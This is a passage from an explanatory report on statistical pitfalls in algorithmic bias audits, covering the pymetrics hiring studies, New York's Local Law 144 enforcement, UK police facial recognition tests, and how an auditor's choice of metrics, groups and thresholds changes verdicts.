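| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

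Both jobs have ratios below the four-fifths cut-off, but the pooled ratio shows perfect equality. Group B's advantage in job 2 does not help a member of group B who applied only for job 1. If the jobs are at different companies, the pooled ratio also does not describe any one employer's decisions.

Pooling can also create a false disparity. Suppose the selection rate is 60% for both groups in job 1 and 20% for both in job 2. If 150 people from group A apply for job 1 and 50 for job 2, and the numbers are reversed for group B, the pooled rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B. The ratio is 0.60 even though the two groups have equal selection rates within each job.

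An auditor can remove the false disparity by calculating the gap within each job and then averaging the gaps. But the average would miss the problem in the table, where 20-point gaps in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor can reliably find that kind of disparity only by looking at each job's result separately.

### The pymetrics studies

Researchers have examined pymetrics, a hiring software company, in both ways. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from randomly chosen people in the pymetrics database. The model then scores applicants for that role, and pymetrics generally recommends those who score above 0.5.

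In 2021 researchers published *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a cooperative audit that pymetrics funded. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, who co-wrote the audit, were also among the pymetrics researchers who later published the company's own results. The audit is evidence of how pymetrics built its models, but it could not establish how they would treat later applicants, who may play the games differently from the people in the training data.

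The acceptable pooled results came from the company's own researchers. In a 2023 article, Kassir, Baker and colleagues combined all applications, regardless of job or employer, and reported selection rates for many demographic groups. They found no differences that would normally prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Their pooled results agreed with the company's. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's selection rate was less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

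| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio to white applicants | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

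The paper's headline finding is that 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. That is 82 of the 772 positions tested for that group, rather than a share of all 1,746. The last column corrects for the number of tests.

Black people submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, about 26% of all their applications. Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the group it recommended most often for each position, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. A larger share of Black women, just over half, applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women, although overall pymetrics recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men.

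Averaging by occupation revealed little of the adverse impact in individual positions. The average ratio for Black applicants was above 0.8 in every occupational category except architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65. In computer and mathematical jobs the average was 0.81, just above the 0.8 cut-off, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants even after correction.

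### Could the results be due to chance?

Testing positions separately leaves fewer applicants in each test. Suppose a model recommends 12 of 20 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants for a job. The impact ratio is 0.67, but one more recommendation for a Black applicant would raise it to 0.83. The standard test divides the gap in selection rates by its expected random variation. The result is 1.0, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would be 3.3, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

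Repeating a significance test hundreds of times still produces false alarms. At a 5% error rate, 772 tests would produce about 39 even if the groups were treated the same in every position. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by strength of evidence and sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. It aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the flagged results, or about four of the 82.

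Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 82 positions for two other reasons. They averaged 488 applications from Black people, so they were not mainly small jobs where one or two decisions could change the result. The data also included almost as many Hispanic as Black applicants, so chance should have affected the two groups about equally often, but only six positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants after correction.

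The method probably misses some real disparities. When a position has few applicants, only a very large gap reaches statistical significance, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 people had stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the total.

Missing race data are a more serious problem, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. In the unrealistic extreme case where all of them were Black, the formula from the New York study puts the pooled ratio for Black applicants anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.7. This wide range shows how much the results depend on the people who answered. If pymetrics recommended Black applicants who stated their race at a different rate from those who did not, the position results could be wrong in either direction.

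### What the pymetrics results leave open

The study does not prove that pymetrics or any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the job or whether the games predict job performance. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Some employers divided applicants into three or five tiers instead of applying a single cut-off at 0.5. Many applicants were outside the US, so the four-fifths rule would not have applied to all these jobs.

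The paper includes no reply from pymetrics, which another company acquired in August 2022. The data agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but no power to block publication. It also entitled pymetrics to have the published results describe any steps it took to fix problems, and the paper describes none.

The study did not re-examine a Local Law 144 audit, because its data ended in December 2022, before New York began enforcing the law. Dunham's (2026) trade press article on the study, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, could mislead readers on this point. The study does show how such an audit could miss a disparity. The city's rules let a vendor supply data from multiple employers, and the worked example in the rules appears to combine that data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors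 measure adverse impact for each position.

That would leave many small employers with too few applicants for a useful test. A vendor could publish the pooled ratio along with the number of positions tested, how many fell below 0.8, how many of those were statistically significant and how many people had applied to them. Readers could see the overall result and the exceptions without the vendor having to name its clients.

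Even separate impact ratios would not show whether the same people are rejected everywhere, which may happen to people of any race when many employers use the same vendor. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% of people would be rejected every time.

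Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to the shared vendor. As evidence, they report finding no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent fictitious CVs to 108 large US companies. But the experimenters had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged them independently.

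### Enforcement since the comptroller's review

The law has little effect if employers can ignore it. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the city's consumer and worker protection commissioner, told the City Council that her department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that the department had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". But applicants can't easily complain about a tool they haven't been told about. Gerchick and colleagues, whose study appeared the same month, knew of no enforcement action under the law.

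In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. The department had particular trouble finding violations by employers that disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to an announcement on the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

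*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that state reviewers found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the department had found one. These were possible breaches of the duty to audit and disclose, so they don't show that 17 tools were biased.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts many of these audits, so it stands to gain business if enforcement becomes stricter.

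A new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first cases and initiatives, which concerned hidden fees, subscriptions, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees. It mentions no case about hiring audits. By October, Levine was setting out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

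The department now has more money and staff, and its new Research and Analytics Division could help it investigate companies that have not published an audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Stricter enforcement would lead more employers to publish audits, but they could still comply by publishing a pooled ratio.

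## Statistical significance and thresholds in police facial recognition tests

The pymetrics data covered more than four million applications, so researchers could test hundreds of positions separately. Police facial recognition software, by contrast, rarely matches the wrong person, so a test may produce only a handful of false matches, too few to show reliably whether one ethnic group is falsely matched more often. UK police forces have nevertheless treated the lack of a statistically significant difference as evidence that their systems are fair.

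In live facial recognition, cameras film people in the street and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts an officer if the score reaches the operating threshold. The true positive rate is the share of watchlisted passers-by who trigger a correct alert. The false positive rate is the share of other passers-by who trigger an alert. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

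### The 2023 test for London's police

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a test of the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Mansfield ran the test for the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, which recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for acting extras, and added police cadets to cover under-18s. The participants included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 white people. During five real deployments in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022, they mixed with the public and each walked past police cameras about ten times.

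The laboratory later replayed the video against different watchlists. To measure the true positive rate, it included the participants' photographs in the watchlist. To measure the false positive rate, it used a watchlist of about 178,000 police custody photographs of other people, so any match to a participant had to be wrong. London's real watchlists had fewer than 10,000 images. The laboratory had more errors to study with the longer list because there were more chances for a false match.

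| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The row for 0.60, the software's default threshold, uses slightly looser face-detection settings than the others. With the same settings as the other rows, the true positive rate was 85% and the software falsely matched two Asian and four Black people.

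Black people made 29% of the walks but accounted for two thirds of the people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56. Mansfield found significant imbalances at 0.58 and 0.56 but not at 0.60 or above. He called the false positive rate equitable at these higher thresholds and recommended that police use them where possible. Under his criteria, a system was equitable if performance did not vary between groups, if the variation was not statistically significant, or if it was too small to matter in practice.

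### Significance, power and equivalence

The second criterion treats a failure to find a difference as evidence of equality. A significance test assumes that two groups have the same underlying rate, then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below 5%. A higher p-value means the data are compatible with equal rates, but may also be compatible with a serious disparity.

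At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and other participants on 90%. The p-value was 5.1%, just above the 5% cutoff for statistical significance, so the system counted as equitable. But the data are reasonably compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about zero to 14 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval).

Statistical power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of people tested. Only 60 of the participants were Black women. Given how much results varied from person to person, a test of this size would detect a true gap of 10 points about 80% of the time, but a true gap of 5 points only about 30%.

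An equivalence test provides evidence of equality. The auditor sets the largest acceptable gap in advance, such as 5 points, and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. An interval from zero to 14 points would fail. The two approaches give police opposite incentives, because a smaller study is less likely to show either equivalence or a significant difference. Under the laboratory's second criterion, a force could therefore improve its chances of a good verdict by testing fewer people.

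### Seven false matches

None of the seven people falsely matched at 0.60 was white, although white people made 45% of the walks. If everyone had been equally likely to be one of the seven, the chance that none was white would have been 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%.

That figure is too low to serve as a fair p-value, because it singles out white people after the results are known. A fairer method adds up the chances of every possible ethnic mix of seven people that is no more likely than the actual one. This gives about 2%, still below the usual 5% cut-off. Mansfield found no significant imbalance but does not name the test he used, and with only seven people, different tests can give different results.

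The age pattern is harder to dismiss. All seven people were in the 21 to 30 age group, which made about a quarter of the walks. The chance that all seven would fall in the same one of the study's four age groups is about 1 in 4,000. The participants and the people in the custody photographs had similar ages, so the watchlist does not obviously account for the result. The study nevertheless described the false positive rate as equitable by age, ethnicity and gender.

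The rarity of false alerts gives the police a better defence. With a watchlist of 10,000 instead of 178,000, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.60 should fall to about 1 in 6,000. Mansfield used searches of still photographs to estimate the rate for each group with a typical London watchlist. It was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, and below 1 in 10,000 for the other three groups. These figures support the claim that few people in any group will trigger a false alert, but that doesn't mean the software treats groups equally.

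At least one public account of Mansfield's study was stronger than his own wording. *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald, 2023) reports that at an October 2023 workshop held by the Metropolitan Police and the Alan Turing Institute, the study's results were summarised as having "demonstrated" that police could operate the system equitably at thresholds of 0.6 and above. Participants questioned the statistical significance of the results and the choice of 0.6. Mansfield had written that a significant imbalance "is not shown" at 0.60 and 0.62, and warned that settings that allow more false alerts would probably affect Black and Asian people disproportionately.

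### Two tests of Essex Police's system

Essex Police uses software from another company, Corsight, which scores matches out of 100. The force once said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equitably, but Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that this figure came from the test of NEC's software. A score of 0.6 from one product is not necessarily equivalent to 60 from another. Essex has used a threshold of 55 since August 2024.

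The force then commissioned two tests of the Corsight software. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory replayed its 2022 footage, this time with 401 participants and about 180,000 custody photographs.

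| At a threshold of 55 | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| How much more often the software recognised Black than white people | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Difference by ethnicity statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Essex's data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to ask both teams why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). In its public statement, the force says it used both studies and favoured neither, but it does not explain the difference.

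Their findings differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Both found that the software recognised Black men best. In the laboratory's results, the gap between Black and white people was 3.2 points at thresholds of both 55 and 40. Individual results varied less at 40, so the difference between ethnic groups was significant at that threshold (p = 4.3%) but not at 55 (p = 23%).

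Whether a difference is significant can also depend on which groups are compared. In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 55, the software recognised Black men on 94.3% of their walks and white men on 86.5%. The laboratory tested all six combinations of ethnicity and gender together and found no significant difference. Comparing just these two groups, using the published standard errors, gives a confidence interval for the gap of roughly 3 to 13 points. Picking the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results overstates the evidence for a difference, but this gap would remain significant after a standard correction for all 15 possible pairs.

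Differences in filming conditions may explain part of the gap between groups, since more Black participants attended on July 28, the day the software recognised people best. Conditions might also help explain why the Cambridge gap was larger, because groups have less room to differ when software recognises about nine people in ten than when it recognises half.

On the same footage, NEC's software recognised Black women least often, whereas Corsight's recognised white men least often, so the results for one product do not apply to another.

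### What Essex said about false matches

The Cambridge test produced six false matches, four of them of Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. If false matches were independent and equally likely for everyone, the chance of four or more out of six would be about 3.2%. The chance of three or more would be about 15%, so the finding depends heavily on one person. The Cambridge report called the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but also "suggestive rather than conclusive", as quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

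After receiving both reports, the force published a statement on the tests, *Live Facial Recognition*, which said, "Neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals." The word "excessively" is defensible, because both studies found few false matches. But four out of six is evidence, though weak, of a disproportionate effect. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of the system, stated flatly that there was no disparity in incorrect identification.

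The National Physical Laboratory's results at a threshold of 55 are weak evidence that the system is fair, because only three people had false matches: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Even if the system treated all groups equally, there would be a 17% chance that none of the three was white. The laboratory acknowledged that there were too few false alerts to reveal differences between groups, but still called the system equitable at this threshold. Its results at lower thresholds are more informative.

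| Threshold | People falsely matched | Asian false positive rate | Black false positive rate | White false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0% | 0.18% | 0% |
| 55 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0% |
| 45 | 27 | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% |

The rate was highest for Black people at every threshold in the table, and the laboratory found significant differences between groups at 50 and below. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 removes most of the false matches and therefore most of the evidence of a disparity, which probably persists on a smaller scale. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, says the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50. It reports no significant differences at 63 and 55 but omits the result at 50.

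As in London, the force's stronger argument is that false alerts are rare. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000 images, so its false positive rates should be about a ninetieth of those in the table. For Black women, the group with the highest rate, this would be roughly 1 in 11,000 at a threshold of 55, below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. However, this estimate is based on a single participant.

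The Essex Police website mixes up these figures. It puts the risk of a false alert at less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure matches the laboratory's result for 180,000 images, while one in 57,000 matches its estimate for 1,800.

### Choosing a threshold

Whether a system is judged equitable can depend on the length of the watchlist as well as the threshold. In its 2026 test, the laboratory accepted a statistically significant difference as equitable if it was too small to matter in practice, which it judged using the limit of 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, it estimated a false positive rate for Black women of about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 images and 1 in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800. It therefore judged the software inequitable at that threshold with the longer watchlist but equitable with the shorter one.

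Cambridge suggested that Essex lower its threshold below 55. The force consulted Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who advised against going below 50 unless circumstances were exceptional. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would miss more offenders. He said the force could use 51, but that recognising 1.7% more people was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms.

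The second figure applies only to the test with 180,000 images. With 2,000 images, the increase would be about one extra false alert for every 39,000 faces. This does not make Taylor's conclusion wrong, because very few passers-by are on a watchlist. Jennings reports 350 positive alerts from about 2.6 million faces over 76 deployments. Based on the laboratory's figures, a threshold of 51 would have added about seven correct alerts and 66 false ones.

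At a threshold of 55, the laboratory's figures predict about 49 false alerts over those deployments, but Essex recorded four. The prediction depends on how many faces the cameras scanned, and the force's website gives a much smaller count, "more than 108,000", for the same 76 deployments. With that count, the laboratory's figures would predict about two false alerts, and the live record would be worse than expected. The larger count behind the estimate of 49 is more plausible, since the force scanned 39,401 faces on one day in October 2024.

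One of the four false alerts shows the limits of raising the threshold. The laboratory saw no false alerts above 61, which is partly why it called the software equitable at 63. But in August 2025 a live camera wrongly matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75.46. On its website, the force blames poor-quality images for all four false alerts, but Jennings says this image file was well above the recommended size, though it showed the child in profile.

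A test with no errors cannot prove that errors never happen. By a common rule of thumb, if 4,000 independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 4,000. The uncertainty is greater for the laboratory's 4,000 walks, which were not independent because about 400 people repeated the walk.

Essex stopped using the system on August 26, 2025, and has linked the pause both to the false alerts that month and to the Cambridge findings. Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* cites a company announcement of no false matches in 353,000 faces. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare at the force's current settings, but it doesn't show how they would be divided between groups, because there were no false matches to compare.

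### Can better recognition be a harm?

Essex Police calls false identification the "central national concern" about the technology. The laboratory considers false alerts generally more serious for the public than missed identifications, because a false alert can lead an officer to stop an innocent person. But a correct alert can lead to an arrest. Bland told Wilding and Booth (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*) that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this warrants further investigation.

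Suppose 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past a camera, and the software recognises 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people. If police arrest everyone it recognises, they will arrest 20% more Black people than white people, although both groups committed the same offences. None of those arrested can reasonably claim a right to escape, but the Black people among them can object that the police enforce the law more effectively against them because of race. The extra arrests would also enter police records, which risk tools may later treat as a measure of crime.

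Watchlists also include missing people and people at risk of harm, who usually benefit from being recognised. Among them, the white people whom the software misses are at a disadvantage. An auditor could separate these effects by reporting recognition rates for each reason people are listed. The list's demographic mix also matters, since a gap in recognition has a greater effect if Black people are already over-represented on the list. Essex does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists.

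The force says its records show no disparity between groups after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. Those records leave out wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise, so they cannot show whether the system misses people in some groups more often than in others. Measuring that requires a test with participants who are known to be present, such as the two Essex commissioned.

The best remedy would be to recognise white people and women more often without recognising Black men less often. Essex says that Corsight has already reduced the disparity and is working on further improvements. If the cameras now run the updated software, neither study tested the version in use.

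### The Police National Database

Police also use facial recognition after an event, for instance to search a database of custody photographs for a face from CCTV. In the 2023 test of NEC's software, the correct person was the top match in all of the roughly 4,000 such searches. Mansfield therefore called this use equitable too. But the participants' photographs were less than two days old, and staff usually retook unsatisfactory ones, so the searches were easier than many that police run.

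Perfect recognition also does not show what happens when the person is not in the database. These searches had no threshold, so the software would still return a list of the closest faces, all of them wrong. Mansfield separately counted 17 participants who scored 0.56 or more against a photograph of someone else, 11 of whom were Black.

The Police National Database, which forces across the UK search, used different software, an algorithm from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory evaluated it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The algorithm's bias became public that December. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said it had learned of the problem only the week before. It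 was disappointed that nobody had told it sooner, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported. The Home Office replied that police had reissued training on the manual checks meant to stop the bias from influencing investigations. Such checks can fail, as in a case Wilding and Booth describe, where police arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

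The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". That assurance depends on how many errors the test produced and on the settings police choose. If investigators lower the threshold to get more leads, they will need new evidence about who is falsely matched.

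## How the auditor's choices change the result

The National Physical Laboratory judged Essex's facial recognition software equitable with a short watchlist and inequitable with a long one, both at a match threshold of 50. In every bias audit, the auditor makes similar choices about which metric and cut-off to use, how to define the groups, which records to leave out and what material to test the system on. Several options may be defensible, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system.

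### Twenty-eight ways to test one model

Suppose a tool decides who receives a benefit, and an auditor compares its true positive rates.

| Group | Eligible people | Approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the majority) | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| B | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| C | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If the auditor combines the three minority groups, their rate is 78%, 2 points below the majority's. If the auditor instead compares every pair of groups, the largest gap is 85 points, because the tool refused the only eligible person in group D. Leaving out group D reduces the largest gap to 35 points, and leaving out group C as well reduces it to 5.

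A multiverse analysis runs every combination of such choices and reports all the results. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied this method to models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They trained 61,440 models by varying nine design decisions, then evaluated each model in 28 ways by combining two methods of grouping people by race, two rules on excluding small groups, and seven test populations, such as everyone, US citizens only or Los Angeles only.

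The metric was the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates, so 0 meant equal rates and 1 meant the largest possible gap. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8%, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. One model with typical variation scored 0.638 when the researchers compared every racial group in the full test data, but they could reduce its score to 0 by changing only the evaluation.

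These figures overstate how much reasonable auditors would disagree. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding racial groups, and few auditors would choose to test a model only in San Francisco, another of the seven options. Many of the extreme scores probably also come from tiny groups, like group D in the example, since the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. The study is better evidence of how much a dishonest auditor could change the result. Publishing the number of people in each group, including those left out, would expose many of these tricks.

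### Several toolkits, one dataset

Auditors who use fairness software still have to make choices. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, applied two popular toolkits and New York's impact ratio to predictions of who earned more than $50,000 in 1994 US census data. The table compares white and non-white people. The New York impact ratio comes from a separate part of the data.

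| Method | Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Difference in selection rates | −0.072 | No bias |
| AI Fairness 360 | Ratio of selection rates | 1.56 | Bias |
| AI Fairness 360 | Difference in true positive rates | −0.012 | No bias |
| Aequitas | Ratio of selection rates | 0.64 | Failed |
| Aequitas | Ratio of false negative rates | 1.03 | Passed |
| New York | Impact ratio | 0.61 | Bias |

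The first two rows describe the same selection rates, about 20% for white people and 13% for non-white people. (A ratio of 1.56 is the same as 0.64 with the groups reversed.) The toolkit flags the ratio but not the difference. A cut-off for differences is lenient when a system selects few people, because even a large relative gap is then only a few percentage points. At selection rates of 90% and 75%, the difference would be twice as large, but the ratio of 0.83 would pass the four-fifths rule.

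The paper also gives a New York impact ratio of 0.37 for the data the toolkits used, although both toolkits' figures imply 0.64. This may be a misprint, but readers can't check without the underlying counts. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the conflicting verdicts to promote an auditing method from Eticas.ai, where two of them work, but this commercial interest doesn't affect the arithmetic of ratios and differences.

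### Formulas and computer settings

Some choices are so technical that an audit summary would rarely mention them. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examines quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. One of its tests looks for proxy discrimination, in which a factor such as credit history partly stands in for race. The analyst estimates the factor's effect on price twice, once ignoring race and once accounting for it. If the estimate changes substantially, the factor may be acting as a proxy.

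To judge whether a shift is due to chance, the analyst needs its standard error, a measure of expected random variation. The usual formula treats the two estimates as independent. If each has a standard error of $10, the formula gives about $14 for the shift. But both estimates come from the same prices, so their errors mostly rise and fall together. If the correlation between the errors is 0.98, the correct standard error is $2. The usual formula would therefore make a $6 shift look unremarkable when it is highly significant.

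With the usual formula, Huang and Hooker flagged none of the 34 insurers for proxy discrimination. With the corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 and exceeded their threshold for practical importance for 16. They had prices and racial makeup only by zip code, so they present the results as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about any insurer.

The numerical precision at which a model runs can change whether it passes an audit. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same language model on the same records with different numerical settings. In one test, the model classified people as employed or not, and the audit allowed the selection rates for men and women to differ by up to 5 percentage points. The model failed at high precision, with a gap of 5.67 points, and passed in a faster, low-precision configuration, with a gap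 of 4.17 points. However, the faster version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When the researchers made it select the same number of people as the high-precision version, it failed too.

Such reversals were uncommon. Changing only the arithmetic, without also compressing the model or switching software, altered no verdict in the planned tests. Whenever a pass-or-fail verdict did change, the margin of error already included the cut-off. Publishing that margin would have made clear that the system was too close to the cut-off for a simple pass or fail.

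### How selective reporting arises

An auditor who tries several analyses and publishes only the most favourable can make a biased system look fair. Suppose a biased system has a 20% chance of passing any one analysis. If the auditor tries ten independent analyses, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with each one tried. A critic can likewise make a fair system look biased by publishing only the tests it fails by chance.

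An audit process can favour a pass even if the auditor makes each decision honestly and doesn't intend that outcome. Suppose an auditor finds a gap between groups, looks more closely at the data and discovers 300 applications with missing dates. Removing them is reasonable, and the gap disappears. But if the first result had shown no gap, the auditor might never have looked for missing dates.

The main remedy is for the auditor to write down the metric, cut-off, groups, exclusions and statistical test before seeing any outcomes, then report any later departure from the plan. Huang and Hooker recommend this, along with a third verdict, "insufficient information", for cases where the data can establish neither a pass nor a fail. The extra verdict can prevent mistakes. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an automated auditor that could see only a system's final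 decisions rarely gave a wrong verdict, because most uncertain cases ended as inconclusive.

Even with a fixed plan, the auditor may use a poor metric, or a vendor may run private tests first and commission a public audit only after finding a method that its product passes. Adding a multiverse analysis would help by showing readers how much the planned result depends on the choices in the plan.

### Why a cut-off does not carry over

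Regulators and toolkits often supply the cut-off, so the auditor doesn't have to choose one. But the same cut-off can be strict in one population and lenient in another. Suppose a tool treats two groups of 100 applicants identically, so their selection rates differ only by chance. The impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 12% of the time if the tool selects about half of all applicants, and nearly 60% of the time if it selects about a tenth.

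Larger samples would solve that problem, but *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one they would not solve. The paper simulates cities in which a protected group is concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. Its metric compares people with similar qualifications who live in different areas, and rises when the person from the area with more members of the protected group gets the worse outcome. Even a fair system scores above zero, because chance alone produces some of these cases.

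How far a fair lender's score is above zero depends on the city. Suppose the lender refuses more people in areas where factories are closing. If the protected group lives mainly in those areas in one city and mainly elsewhere in another, the lender will have a higher score in the first city even though it applies the same fair rule in both.

Jafta and colleagues set a cut-off that only 5% of fair cities would exceed if outcomes did not cluster by area. When they applied it to fair cities where outcomes did cluster for legitimate reasons, it wrongly flagged up to 21% of cities with 800 people. With 1,600 people, it still flagged 17.8%.

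The researchers instead propose calculating a cut-off for each city. The auditor models how a fair system would behave there, simulates its decisions hundreds of times and finds the score that only 5% of the simulations exceed. The researchers chose two cities to illustrate the difference.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed cut-off | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
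| Verdict with the borrowed cut-off | Flagged | Not flagged |
| City's own cut-off | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the city's own cut-off | Not flagged | Flagged |

Local cut-offs do not make up for weak data. In the more realistic simulations, where the auditor had to estimate each area's makeup, they reduced wrongly flagged cities from 9.2% to 3.4%. But they also reduced the share of unfair cities detected from 27.4% to 22.4%, so either method would miss most unfair cities.

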